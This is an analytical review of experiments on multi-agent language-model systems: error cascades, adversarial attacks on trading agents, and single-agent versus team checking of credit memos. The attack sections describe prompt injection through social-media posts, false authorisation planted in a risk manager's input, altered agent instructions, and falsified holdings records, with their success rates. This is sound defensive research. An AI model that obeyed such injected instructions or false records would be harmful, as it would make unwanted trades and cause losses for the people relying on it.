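The largest experiment on natural errors used general-knowledge topics rather than finance. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of language models write about ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. The first model answered a prompt. Each later model received the prompt and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version. Half of the 500 chains had two agents and half had three, giving 1,250 answers in total.

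Software split each answer into single factual claims and compared them with reference facts on the topic. A language model also judged whether each claim had support. The hallucination score combines the two results and runs from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Factual accuracy is a separate measure of how closely an answer's claims agree with the reference facts.

| | First agent | Second agent | Third agent |
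|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score, two-agent chains | 0.413 | 0.345 | |
| Hallucination score, three-agent chains | 0.422 | 0.352 | 0.272 |
| Factual accuracy, three-agent chains | 0.789 | 0.783 | 0.769 |

(We calculated the second agent's figures in the three-agent chains from the published averages.) Jamshidi and colleagues conclude that later agents act as "corrective filters" but slightly reduce accuracy.

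GPT-5.3 seems to have gone first in every chain, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. GPT-5.3's average score of 0.4176 is exactly the average of the two first-agent scores, and LLaMA's average of 0.2724 is the same as the third agent's. The three models' averages also reproduce the overall average of 0.3609 if GPT-5.3 and DeepSeek wrote 500 answers each and LLaMA wrote 250. With the models in this order, the score would fall along the chain if later agents corrected earlier ones, but also if LLaMA simply scored lower than GPT-5.3 in any position.

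The single-agent baseline doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Its score of 0.417 and accuracy of 0.792 match GPT-5.3's figures in first place, so comparing the baseline with the full chain means comparing GPT-5.3 with LLaMA. The paper has no result for LLaMA working alone.

### Changing the order of the models

A further test is more informative, because it put the three models in all six possible orders.

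| Order | Final hallucination score | Final factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, DeepSeek, LLaMA | 0.263 | 0.772 |
| DeepSeek, GPT-5.3, LLaMA | 0.271 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.3, LLaMA, DeepSeek | 0.286 | 0.776 |
| LLaMA, GPT-5.3, DeepSeek | 0.304 | 0.781 |
| LLaMA, DeepSeek, GPT-5.3 | 0.326 | 0.789 |
| DeepSeek, LLaMA, GPT-5.3 | 0.338 | 0.791 |

GPT-5.3 averages 0.418 when it is first in the chain and 0.332 when it is third and has earlier answers to work from, an improvement of 0.086. LLaMA averages 0.267 in third position, which is 0.065 better than GPT-5.3. By our arithmetic, a little over half of the fall along the chain therefore comes from position and the rest from the change of model. This estimate assumes that the order test used the same topics and scoring as the main runs. Jamshidi and colleagues don't report how many chains they ran for each order.

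Even the part due to position may not come from agents correcting errors. If later agents replaced false claims with true ones, factual accuracy should rise, but GPT-5.3's accuracy is practically the same in third place (0.790) as in first (0.792). Across the six orders, accuracy tends to be highest where the hallucination score is worst. The drop in accuracy along the main chains also looks like an effect of the model, since accuracy falls to about 0.77 only when LLaMA writes last.

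This may be because later agents write vaguer claims, or word them more like the reference facts. The scoring formula also adds a penalty for resemblance to known kinds of hallucination that never reaches zero, so even a claim that repeats a reference fact word for word can get a positive score. A score of 0.272 therefore does not mean that 27% of the claims are false.

Jamshidi and colleagues also matched each claim with the closest one in the next answer. They classed 35% of claims as corrected, 19% as weakened, 21% as preserved errors and 7% as amplified errors. Another 11% disappeared, and 4% were true claims that the next agent distorted or needlessly removed. These categories depend partly on the same hallucination score, so a change of model could be mistaken for a correction. The categories also leave out any false claim that a later agent invents, since it has no counterpart in the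 earlier answer.

Planting an error in a chain would directly test whether the agents correct it. The paper describes chains with planted errors and chains with five or seven agents, but gives no results for either.

The findings would be hard to apply to a loan file in any case. A model can correct a false statement about photosynthesis because it learned the subject in training, but it has no such knowledge of an applicant's salary.

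### Reaching a layer, changing a decision, losing money

The financial experiments plant errors and measure three different outcomes:

- An error *reaches* a later layer if it appears in that layer's input.
- It *changes the decision* if the team would have decided differently without it.
- It *costs money* if the changed decision turns out worse than the original one.

Suppose a false article reports that a regulator has fined a company. The trader agent may read about the fine and keep the shares anyway. If it sells, the error has changed the decision, but the portfolio still benefits if the price then falls for some other reason. A lender that approves a loan because of an invented income loses nothing if the borrower repays.

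All three outcomes appear in *AutoRedTrader*, an experiment in which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fed misleading news to a Bitcoin trading agent on 60 days in March and April 2023. Their software made small changes to real articles and learned from the agent's reactions which changes worked. For comparison, they adapted three existing methods of writing misleading text: LIFE, AutoRedTeamer and Pliny. The target was a single agent with a memory, so the experiment did not test the effects of layering.

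| Source of false news | Share of retrieved items that were false | Decisions changed, of 60 (our arithmetic) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 23.5% |
| AutoRedTrader | 69% | 16 | 22.3% |
| AutoRedTeamer | 44% | 13 | 44.2% |
| Pliny | 35% | 10 | 52.7% |
| LIFE | 73% | 9 | 39.9% |

LIFE's articles made up the largest share of what the agent retrieved but changed the fewest decisions. Pliny's articles changed ten decisions and more than doubled the return. Only AutoRedTrader lowered the return, by 1.2 points, and a difference that small over two months could easily be luck.

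The 69% figure is the share of retrieved items that were false, so it measures how much of what the agent read came from the attacker. Ren and colleagues incorrectly describe it in their survey as the share of false items that reached the agent's decision.

The altered news may not account for all of the decisions that changed (16 out of 60, or 26.7%). AutoRedTrader also altered the agent's instructions to encourage habits such as overconfidence. Without that step, 14 decisions changed. Liu and colleagues do not report how many would change if the agent ran twice on the same genuine news. When they gave the agent a summary of recent price movements to weigh against the articles, the number of changed decisions fell from 16 to 11.

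In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) manipulated headlines in ways that human readers could not see. In their system, language models judge the tone of the news and a trading algorithm uses the results, so again there is no layered team. According to Ren and colleagues, altering the headlines on a single day cut the annual return by 3.67 points on average and by 17.70 at most. That average one-day loss is about three times the loss AutoRedTrader caused in two months of daily false news. The loss evidently depends heavily on the trading rule and the timing.

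### Biased posts in a layered team

Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, measured how false information affected successive layers of a team. Three analysts read social media, news and company accounts, a coordinator combined their reports into a forecast, and the trade then passed through a risk control. The researchers added strongly negative posts about Apple to the social media feed and replayed November 2021. They also tested a single agent that read all three sources.

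They varied the share of planted posts and compared each agent's forecast with its forecast in a run without any. A negative shift means a more pessimistic forecast. The first five rows below come from GPT-4o-mini and the last two from Qwen2.5-7B.

| | 15% planted | 45% planted | 75% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the team's social media analyst | −0.78 | −1.20 | −1.41 |
| Shift in the team's coordinator | −0.41 | −0.54 | −0.59 |
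| Shift in the single agent | −1.15 | −1.42 | −1.39 |
| Team's change in return (points) | −0.6 | −3.6 | −4.4 |
| Single agent's change in return (points) | −5.2 | −5.7 | −5.4 |
| Qwen team's change in return (points) | −1.5 | −4.7 | −6.1 |
| Qwen single agent's change in return (points) | −4.5 | −4.7 | −4.7 |

The coordinator's forecast moved about half as far as the analyst's, so the error clearly weakened between the two layers. Sua and colleagues attribute this to the other two analysts, whose sources contained no planted material. But the single agent read those sources too, and its forecast moved much further. Perhaps the team benefits from summarising each source separately. The coordinator receives three reports, only one of them on social media, however many posts the attacker writes, while a single agent has all the posts in its context.

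With Qwen, the team of agents lost more than the single agent once planted posts made up at least 60% of the feed, although Sua and colleagues conclude that a single agent is the most fragile design with both models.

The coordinator also amplified one kind of disturbance, planted posts that were positive or negative at random. With GPT-4o-mini, the analyst's forecast rose slightly in these runs, and the coordinator's rise was 18% to 65% larger (our arithmetic). Returns also rose slightly.

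Two redesigned teams lost at most 1.3 points. One had separate coordinators for the optimistic and pessimistic cases, and the other had three coordinators with overlapping tasks. In both teams, a final coordinator merged the other coordinators' views. These teams make more model calls, so some of the benefit may come from extra computation.

The experiment covers one stock in one month, with five runs of each setting. Sua and colleagues note that in a falling market a gloomy story may match the facts, in which case the same attack could raise returns.

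### Attacking one role at a time

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, attacked a layered team with the same main roles as TradingAgents. The team ran on GPT-4.1 models and made daily decisions on four large American companies and Bitcoin in the first quarter of 2026, after the models' training data ended. For each attack, the researchers chose "buy" or "sell" as the target and counted how often the final decision switched to it on days when the team had decided something else without the attack.

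They planted false material in 10% of the items the analysts read and interfered with the other agents' instructions or input. The money column gives the median effect of one successful switch on a $100,000 portfolio.

| Agent attacked | Means | Switched to sell | Switched to buy | Median effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst | False articles | 21.8% | 19.1% | $0 |
| Social media analyst | Instructions hidden in posts | 29.8% | 24.0% | $0 |
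| Researcher | Altered instructions | 41.9% | 53.3% | $0 |
| Trader | Altered instructions | 18.0% | 13.8% | −$85 |
| Risk manager | False authorisation in its input | 95.5% | 98.9% | $0 |

No later agent can undo a mistake by the risk manager. The attack on the trader, which acts one step earlier, succeeded least often. The risk manager may have rejected the trader's bad proposals, but each role faced a different kind of attack, and Na and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Repeating the attack on the trader without the risk manager would test this explanation.

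Some of the lower percentages may include decisions that would have changed without an attack. When Na and colleagues repeated the attacked runs, success rates differed by about four points on average between repetitions. They did not report how often a second run without an attack would reach the target decision.

The zeros in the last column arise largely because the backtest portfolio holds either the asset or cash. Switching "hold" to "buy" has no effect when the portfolio is already invested, and switching "hold" to "sell" has no effect when it is in cash. The average effect per attempt ranged from a loss of $60 to a gain of $40.

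The median of zero measures the effect of one changed decision at a time, so it doesn't show that the attacks are harmless. Na and colleagues also ran attacks throughout the quarter on four simpler teams, each with three analysts. For the next table, we averaged the success rates of three attacks. The last two columns show how far the return exceeded that of buying and holding, first without an attack and then with false news or posts that favoured buying.

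| Design | Switched to sell | Switched to buy | Excess return, no attack (points) | Excess return, attacked (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 35.0% | +12.3 | +0.1 |
| Analysts revise after reading each other | 4.4% | 29.1% | +6.3 | +1.5 |
| One agent combines the reports | 27.4% | 39.5% | +5.4 | +2.6 |
| Chain | 13.2% | 48.1% | +4.6 | −0.1 |

Under sustained attack, the teams lost most of their advantage over buying and holding. The voting team, which earned the most without an attack, lost the most under one. It almost never switched to "sell", but this is weak evidence of good judgement because it chose "hold" on 96% of days even without an attack. The attacker could produce a sale only if an honest analyst also voted to sell. Producing a purchase was easier because at least one honest analyst already favoured buying on 45% of the relevant days, so one corrupted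 vote could complete a majority.

A single agent with the same inputs switched to "buy" in 70.2% of cases, well above the rate for any of the four teams. With Qwen3, a different model, the single agent switched in 87.9% of cases and the teams in 60.1% to 82.2%. But the comparison favours the teams, because one of the three attacks rewrites an agent's objective, which affects one of three analysts in a team but the only decision-maker in a single-agent system. Separate results for the false news and posts would allow a fairer comparison.

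### False records of what an agent owns

An error can also enter through a system's own records. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) disturbed different components of two trading systems over one month of NASDAQ-100 prices. The first, a free agent, chose its own tools, while the second, a staged agent, followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and execution. The staged agent resembles a short chain, but neither system had managers reviewing analysts' work.

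Each cell below gives the clean result first, then the disturbed one. "Largest position" is the highest share of the portfolio held in a single stock.

| Component disturbed | Free agent's return | Free agent's largest position | Staged agent's return | Staged agent's largest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 11.6% → 5.3% | 80% → 77% | No clean run → 5.8% | No clean run → 19% |
| Decision instructions | 7.8% → 0.9% | 39% → 100% | 0.9% → 0.6% | 19% → 16% |
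| Stored trading history | 7.8% → 1.9% | 39% → 43% | 1.0% → −0.2% | 16% → 15% |
| Reported current holdings | 7.8% → 9.8% | 39% → 63% | 0.9% → −61.0% | 19% → 100% |

The last row shows why a return is a poor measure of how well a system handled an error. Both agents lost control of their portfolios, but the free agent ended the month with a higher return than in its clean run. Its records always showed that it owned none of a certain stock, so it kept buying more and made money when the price rose. The staged agent's records always showed that it still owned shares, so it kept selling. It was allowed to sell short, and its losses grew as the market went up.

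Later stages could not catch this error because they relied on the same false record. The correct trades were in a separate log throughout the experiment, and a simple program that compared the two would have found the mismatch.

Yan and colleagues also supplied false prices that showed a crash and then a recovery. The free agent bought during the false crash and sold everything the next day. A day later, it incorrectly counted nine Apple shares as still in its portfolio and did nothing. The agent made this second error itself, so checking only whether the false prices reached the decision would miss it.

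The conclusion about news is less certain. Yan and colleagues say that the staged agent's 5.8% return under false news is close to its clean result, but its clean return in their other tests was about 1%. They suggest that the fixed sequence partly protected it. Investing less may have protected it just as much, since it had only 27% of its money invested, compared with 69% for the free agent under the same attack. Each result also appears to come from one month and one run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

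### Safeguards in published designs

A later agent that reads only a false article may be unable to tell that it is false. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tested this over 10,000 decisions by a trading agent on 15 stocks. It reports that invented news succeeded 62% of the time on average, because it contained the same signs of credibility as real news. It concludes that no filter can separate the two from their content alone, and recommends checking where an article came from. It also recommends testing any filter on real news, because a filter that blocked every article would stop every attack.

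Published trading systems rarely include such checks. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, audited 15 academic designs and the released code for seven of them. No paper described both verifying a source and confirming its claims elsewhere. None described a way to stop trading without waiting for a language model, and none of the released code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. Four of the seven code releases lacked a component that their paper or documentation described, and one of these was missing its risk agent.

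These gaps matter for layered teams because a language-model risk manager can be misled by text, as Na and colleagues' attack showed. A fixed limit in ordinary code would still allow some bad trades, but false text in the agent's input could not override it.

Wang and Saxena use a separate category for compromised agents that pass harm on to others. It covers spread between trading systems and through the market, a wider scope than the layers of one team. Using published attack success rates, they estimate that one compromised agent could start an outbreak if ten agents read the same channel, even if they use the most resistant leading model. In a simple model of contagion, ten readers are enough for an outbreak if each has more than a one-in-ten chance of being compromised and then spreading the harm to ten more (our arithmetic).

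Agents can also cause harm together without passing errors to one another. Wang and Saxena found that three language models each sold an entire position after one false headline. They then simulated a market with 400 agents that behaved the same way, and the headline caused a crash in every run. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the models prevented the crash. The simulation assumes that all the agents read the headline and place their orders within one decision cycle, so a shared source can do this much damage even if the agents never message one another.

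## One reviewer or several: missed defects and false alarms in credit memos

A lender can have one agent check an entire credit memo or have several agents each check a part. According to Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents*, a model generally does better on a complex task with several considerations if each one gets its own call. The guide offers no data for this, and it also advises adding complexity only when doing so demonstrably improves results. In October 2026 Liu tested a narrow form of the claim by comparing one agent that checked six requirements with three agents that checked two each.

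### Six requirements and three agents

Liu's 300 synthetic memos are about 1,100 words each. They use records from a public credit-card dataset, with invented incomes and employment details. Liu paired the six requirements as follows.

| Agent | Requirements it checks |
|---|---|
| 1 | Income figures in the affordability calculation match the income stated under employment. The approved limit is the same throughout. |
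| 2 | Written-out sums about monthly income are correct. The limit, quoted as a multiple of income, is correct. |
| 3 | Statements about repayment agree with the six-month history. Periods of employment are possible given the applicant's age and education. |

Checking one requirement on one memo counts as one check, which makes 1,800 in total. Of these, 1,136 are clean and 664 contain a defect of one of three kinds:

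- A bare defect (205 cases) contradicts another statement and gives no reason. One memo puts monthly income at NT$23,200, then uses NT$46,900 to calculate a ratio.
- A masked defect (229) comes with an explanation. One memo states an income of NT$37,000 but tests affordability on NT$31,700, explaining that it left out NT$5,300 of overtime. The subtraction is right, but the requirement calls for the stated income.
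- An arithmetic defect (230) is a wrong sum or ratio.

Liu compared four arrangements, always using the same model and the same wording for each requirement:

- One agent checks all six requirements in a single call.
- A team of three agents divides them as in the table. The agents work in parallel on the full memo, and nobody reviews their verdicts.
- An informed team (Liu calls it "scoped") divides them in the same way, but each prompt also lists the other four requirements and explains that other reviewers are judging them.
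- Three draws run the single agent's prompt three times. Software then flags a requirement if at least two draws flag it, or, under a looser rule, if any draw does.

Every prompt told the agent to decide each requirement once, in at most three sentences, and not to return to it. Liu added this instruction because one model, when left to reason freely, kept revising its answer until it ran out of space.

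### More defects caught, more false alarms

Before the runs, Liu made two main predictions, that the team would catch more masked defects than the single agent and that it would raise more false alarms. Liu tested both on two models in each family and, to allow for the multiple tests, used 98.75% confidence intervals for these predictions instead of the usual 95%.

Each cell below gives the share of all defects caught, then the share of clean checks wrongly flagged.

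| Model | One agent | Team | Informed team | Two of three draws | Any of three draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.3%, 16.0% | 73.3%, 25.4% | 75.3%, 27.3% | 58.9%, 14.0% | 85.4%, 35.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 79.2%, 4.7% | 83.4%, 7.6% | 81.5%, 6.2% | 84.0%, 4.8% | 95.6%, 17.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 82.5%, 1.3% | 87.7%, 2.5% | 85.8%, 1.3% | 84.3%, 0.3% | 92.9%, 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.4%, 0.0% | 99.1%, 1.3% | 99.4%, 0.3% | 99.7%, 0.0% | 100.0%, 0.1% |

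The team caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of the masked defects with three of the models. The gain was significant at the stricter level for Qwen3.5 27B and Haiku, but not for Qwen3.5 9B. Sonnet's single agent already caught every masked defect, so the team could not improve on it. The team raised more false alarms with all four models, and the increase was significant at the stricter level for all but Haiku. With Sonnet, the team caught two fewer defects than the single agent and raised 15 false alarms, while the single agent raised none.

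The team used 2.2 to 2.4 times as many tokens, but balanced accuracy changed by two points or less. An agent that flagged statements more readily, without getting better at telling good ones from bad, would produce much the same pattern. Liu's analysis is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it. With Haiku, the margin of error is wide enough that the whole gain in defects caught could be a real improvement in judgement.

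Three secondary predictions had mixed results. Liu expected no difference on bare defects, but the team caught 3 to 13 points more with the three weaker models. On masked defects, the team clearly beat a majority of three draws only with Haiku. False alarms rose less with the larger Qwen model, as Liu had predicted, but not with the larger Claude model.

Liu added the informed team after seeing the other results, but committed to two more predictions before running it. Liu made no predictions about balanced accuracy, costs or the looser three-draw rule, so those comparisons are exploratory and deserve less confidence.

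The totals also combine gains on some requirements with losses on others. Haiku's team caught 34 more defects than its single agent, and 17 of them involved the repayment history (our arithmetic). On income multiples, the team caught about eight fewer defects than the single agent and raised about nine more false alarms.

### The housing-allowance mistake

Liu read the Sonnet team's 15 false alarms and found that most had the same cause. Suppose a memo gives a salary of NT$40,000 under employment, and another sentence adds a housing allowance of NT$5,000 to reach NT$45,000. Agent 1, which checks that income figures match, flags the NT$45,000. But the sum is correct, and the sentence is not part of the affordability calculation. The sentence falls under the requirement about sums, which appears only in agent 2's prompt. The single agent has both requirements and did not make this mistake.

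Listing the other requirements in each prompt cut the Sonnet team's false alarms from 15 to 3, with no loss of defects caught. The Haiku team's fell from 28 to 15, the same number as its single agent raised, but this drop was significant only at the 95% level. The share of defects the Haiku team caught also fell by about two points. With Qwen3.5 9B, false alarms rose from 288 to 310. The agents may have benefited from knowing what lay outside their own job, or the mention of other reviewers may have made them more cautious. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

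Some false alarms point to real errors. An agent may report a breach of its own requirement but quote a sentence that is defective under a different one. Liu calls these flags misfiled, and they account for 17 of the Haiku team's 28 false alarms but one of the single agent's 15. Without them, the team has fewer false alarms than the single agent, 11 to 14. Sonnet's team still has seven, while the single Sonnet agent has none. Liu identified misfiled flags by matching text and checked only twelve by hand, so the counts are approximate.

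### The price of a missed defect

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common defects are, and Liu's 37% defect rate is far higher than the rate in practice. A rate near 2% may be more realistic for documents that language models draft. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) checked 77,272 claims in investment memos against company filings. The filings contradicted 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims, depending on the system that wrote the memo. Because each memo makes about 50 or 60 claims, between 37% and 41% of the memos still contained at least one that the filings contradicted. The true error rate could be higher, since the paper leaves blank the results of its audit of supposedly correct claims.

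In 10,000 checks with 2% defects, 200 would be defective and 9,800 clean. The next table applies Haiku's published rates to them (our arithmetic).

| Arrangement | Defects caught, of 200 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 165 | 127 |
| Team | 175 | 245 |
| Informed team | 172 | 127 |
| Two of three draws | 169 | 29 |
| Any of three draws | 186 | 284 |

The team catches about 10 more defects than the single agent but raises about 118 more false alarms (112 using Liu's unrounded counts). More than half of the single agent's flags would be correct, compared with only 42% of the team's.

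To weigh the two errors, let p be the share of checks with a defect, H the share of defects caught and F the false-alarm rate. The average cost of errors per check is

p × (1 − H) × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × F × cost of a false alarm.

If the team catches more defects, it has the lower cost when

cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm > (ΔF ÷ ΔH) × (1 − p) ÷ p,

where ΔF and ΔH are the team's increases in false alarms and in defects caught. Liu's results give these break-even ratios.

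| Model | 37% defective | 5% | 2% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.3 | 15 | 38 | 77 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 1.2 | 13 | 34 | 68 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 11 | 22 |

For a lender with defects in 2% of its memos, the Haiku team is therefore better than a single call only if a missed defect costs more than about 11 false alarms. If clearing a false alarm takes ten minutes, a miss would have to cost more than nearly two hours of staff pay, which a bad loan easily could. The estimate of 11 is rough, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 32 (our arithmetic). Sonnet has no break-even ratio because its team caught fewer defects than a single call did.

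These figures assume that the false-alarm rate stays the same when defects become rarer, which is doubtful for misfiled flags. A flag can be misfiled only if the memo has a defect under another requirement. That was true of about 90% of clean checks in Liu's test, but it would be true of only about 10% at a 2% defect rate. If misfiled flags fell in proportion, nearly all of the Haiku team's extra false alarms would disappear, and dividing the work would look worthwhile. The Sonnet team would still gain nothing from it. This calculation is ours and rests on a few dozen flags.

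A lender's choice also depends on who handles the flags. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that detect invented citations, recommends choosing a tool that misses few of them if a person will filter the flags later, and one that raises few false alarms if reviewers' time is scarce.

### Three draws from one agent

A team of three makes three model calls, so a fair comparison also gives the single agent three calls. Under the any-of-three rule, the single agent caught more defects than the team did, and this held for all four models. Its balanced accuracy was also higher with the two Claude models, by 2.4 points for Haiku and 1.1 for Sonnet, and both differences were significant.

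| Balanced accuracy | One agent | Team | Two of three draws | Any of three draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 72.6% | 74.0% | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 87.3% | 87.9% | 89.6% | 89.1% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 90.6% | 92.6% | 92.0% | 95.0% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.7% | 98.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

Sonnet's three draws together caught all 664 defects with one false alarm. For the Qwen models, Liu used a more random setting for the repeated draws to keep the answers from being near copies, so the setting could explain some of the difference. Three draws and the team make the same number of calls, but three draws use about 3 times the single agent's tokens, while the team uses 2.2 to 2.4 times.

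Repetition seems to work because Haiku's draws rarely raise the same false alarm. Each draw wrongly flags about 1% of clean checks, and at least one of the three flags 2.9%, almost the sum of the separate rates, so requiring two flags removes most false alarms. Misses recur more often. All three draws missed the same 7% of defects, compared with less than 1% if their misses were independent (our arithmetic). More draws would leave many of these defects undetected.

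Liu also compared the costs of the five arrangements at a 2% defect rate, with a miss costing 1 to 200 times as much as a false alarm. The team never had the lowest cost with any model. Two of three draws had the lowest cost until a miss cost roughly 15 to 55 times as much as a false alarm, depending on the model, and any of three had the lowest cost above that. These costs include errors but not tokens.

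Other studies also find limits to voting. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the benefit came within the first three to five votes. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tested reviewers of hardware code, recommends combining different models rather than running one model repeatedly. But *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) estimates that when four systems searched annual reports for financial thresholds that borrowers had agreed to meet, all four missed the threshold in one in eight of the filings that had one.

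### Similar trades in other reviews

In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in longer financial documents. They planted 4,123 errors of 15 types in 973 documents, mostly Chinese, and compared asking models to find all the types at once with asking for one type per query. The next table gives averages for five small-model configurations that received the whole document and a few worked examples.

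| Query | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types at once | 28.5% | 36.9% | 30.6% |
| One type per query | 36.7% | 15.8% | 21.1% |

Asking about one type of error at a time found more errors but cut precision by more than half. Part of the drop may come from real errors reported under the wrong type, because He and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it also named the right type. For example, a model that pointed out a wrong unit when asked about dates would have found a real error, but its precision would have fallen.

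Models' tendency to stop too soon may explain part of the gain in recall. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, auditing agents given records with two planted defects reported exactly one of them in 62% to 100% of tasks. Liu's form required a separate verdict on every requirement, so even the single agent could not stop at the first defect.

When He and colleagues split the documents into chunks, their table shows the opposite pattern, with higher precision and lower recall for one type per query. This may be a printing error. They write that asking for all types at once consistently gives a better F1, which fits the chunked results only if the table's headings are swapped.

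Whether dividing the work helps may depend on the length of the material. Peng and colleagues found that every model they tested became less accurate when one call had to judge four or five criteria on coding records averaging 49,000 tokens. On research reports of about 7,000 tokens, the number of criteria made little difference. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise found that three models graded chemistry answers about equally well whether they applied the whole marking scheme in one call or one criterion at a time. Liu's memos are shorter than the research reports, so they are a weak test of the guide's rule for complex tasks.

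Liu's test also contains no omissions, such as a memo that leaves out a car loan. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed facts from notes of medical consultations and asked models to spot the faulty notes. None of eight ways of asking for an overall judgement separated faulty notes from complete ones at an acceptable rate of false alarms, even with eight draws. Models did better when they listed the facts in the consultation and looked for each one in the note. A pipeline with a separate call for each fact flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single call that followed the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Listing the facts seems to have mattered more than dividing the work among separate calls.

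### From a flat team to a hierarchy

Liu's results also depend on the instruction to decide once. Liu reran the single agent and the team on 100 memos without that instruction, and the team's excess of false alarms over the single agent grew with all four models. With Qwen3.5 27B, the team no longer caught more defects than the single agent, and its balanced accuracy was 5.9 points lower, partly because some team calls ran out of space before giving a verdict. But Haiku's team had a 2.6-point advantage without the instruction.

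Liu tested only one way of pairing the requirements, and ran each arrangement once. A pairing that gave both income requirements to the same agent might have avoided the housing-allowance mistake. The guide recommends one requirement per call, which remains untested on these memos. The defects are artificial contradictions that a program can verify, so the rates may not apply to questions such as whether an applicant's business plan is realistic.

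The team has no manager agent, so the experiment is evidence about the first layer of a hierarchy such as MASCA, not about the manager. In the 10,000-check example, a manager above the Haiku team would receive about 420 flags, of which 245 would be false. To match or beat the single agent on both kinds of error, the manager would have to dismiss at least 118 of the false flags and no more than 10 of the 175 real ones. It could find the 25 defects the team missed only by reading the memos itself.

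Later stages had a similar effect in a different kind of review, which looked for discrepancies between scientific papers and their computer code (*Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). By our arithmetic from the published percentages, a single agent found 54 of 92 known discrepancies and made 5 false reports. A basic team found 69 but made 24 false reports. Adding filters for trivial details and a round of negotiation raised the number found to 74 and cut the false reports to 5. The negotiating agents rechecked the paper and the code before changing a verdict.

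## A layered team against one model with the same budget

Liu matched budgets by letting one agent make as many calls as the team. Matching is harder when agents look for their own information and choose how many steps to take. Kim and colleagues tried to match budgets in this harder setting, across 260 combinations of model, task set and team design. One of their six task sets is financial.

### Gains in finance, losses in planning

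The financial tasks are 50 questions from Bigeard and colleagues' Finance Agent benchmark, which covers the kind of research an entry-level analyst does. The other five sets cover office work, web browsing, making objects in Minecraft, fixing software and running commands on a computer. Kim and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5. Every design had the same tools and task instructions.

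The next table shows average success rates. We calculated the figures marked "about" from published percentage changes, and the last peer-debate figure from the scores of individual models.

| Task set | Single agent | Unconnected agents | Peer debate | Orchestrated team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | about 55% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| WorkBench (office work) | 62.9% | about 56% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
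| BrowseComp-Plus (web browsing) | 31.8% | about 21% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| PlanCraft (Minecraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 33.2% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (commands) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 32.2% | 27.8% |

In finance, the orchestrated team beat the single agent by 28 percentage points. Teams without a hierarchy achieved most of that gain. Agents that didn't communicate with each other beat the single agent by about 20 points, and peers that debated beat it by 26. The orchestrated team led the peers by about one question in 50. The hybrid team, which has an orchestrator and some messages between workers, scored 60.4%, slightly less than the peers.

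The scoring may explain part of the unconnected agents' gain. The software joins their answers without comparing them, and the benchmark's grader checks for the points an expert would make. Three joined answers are more likely to include those points than one. Joining answers doesn't help in Minecraft, where the agent has to make the object.

Kim and colleagues checked the agents' logs to see why finance and planning differ. On a question about a merger, the single agent searched the news, then the company's filings, and had covered too little by its seventh turn. The team gave news and regulation to one agent, filings to another and the effect on operations to a third. In the Minecraft planning task, a single agent needed three turns to make a wall, one each to look up the recipe, move the stone and craft. The team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that every agent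 could already see, so only the third did necessary work. A loan file involves both work that can be split and steps that must be done in order. Agents can read payslips and look up an employer at the same time, but the affordability calculation has to wait for the income figure.

The size of the finance gain is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. The orchestrated teams scored 63.6% with Anthropic's models, 74.0% with Google's and 79% with OpenAI's. Each company supplied three models, so the overall average should be 72.2%, but the paper gives 63.1%, which is lower than any of the three company scores. The single agents' scores by company average 34.2%, close to the published 34.9%. The teams therefore scored either 28 or 38 percentage points higher than the single agents.

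### Were the budgets equal?

Kim and colleagues state that they matched all designs on reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. They also report a 285% "overhead" for the orchestrated team. This is compatible with equal token budgets because the figure matches the increase in turns, from an average of 7.2 for the single agent to 27.7 for the team. The single agent would therefore have about 667 tokens per turn and the team about 173 (our arithmetic).

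Other figures in the paper are inconsistent with matched token use. The single agent and the orchestrated team had almost the same average success rate, but the single agent's success per 1,000 tokens was 3.1 times the team's (67.7 against 21.5), so the team must have used about three times as many tokens. In one passage, Kim and colleagues also describe the overheads as token budgets 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's.

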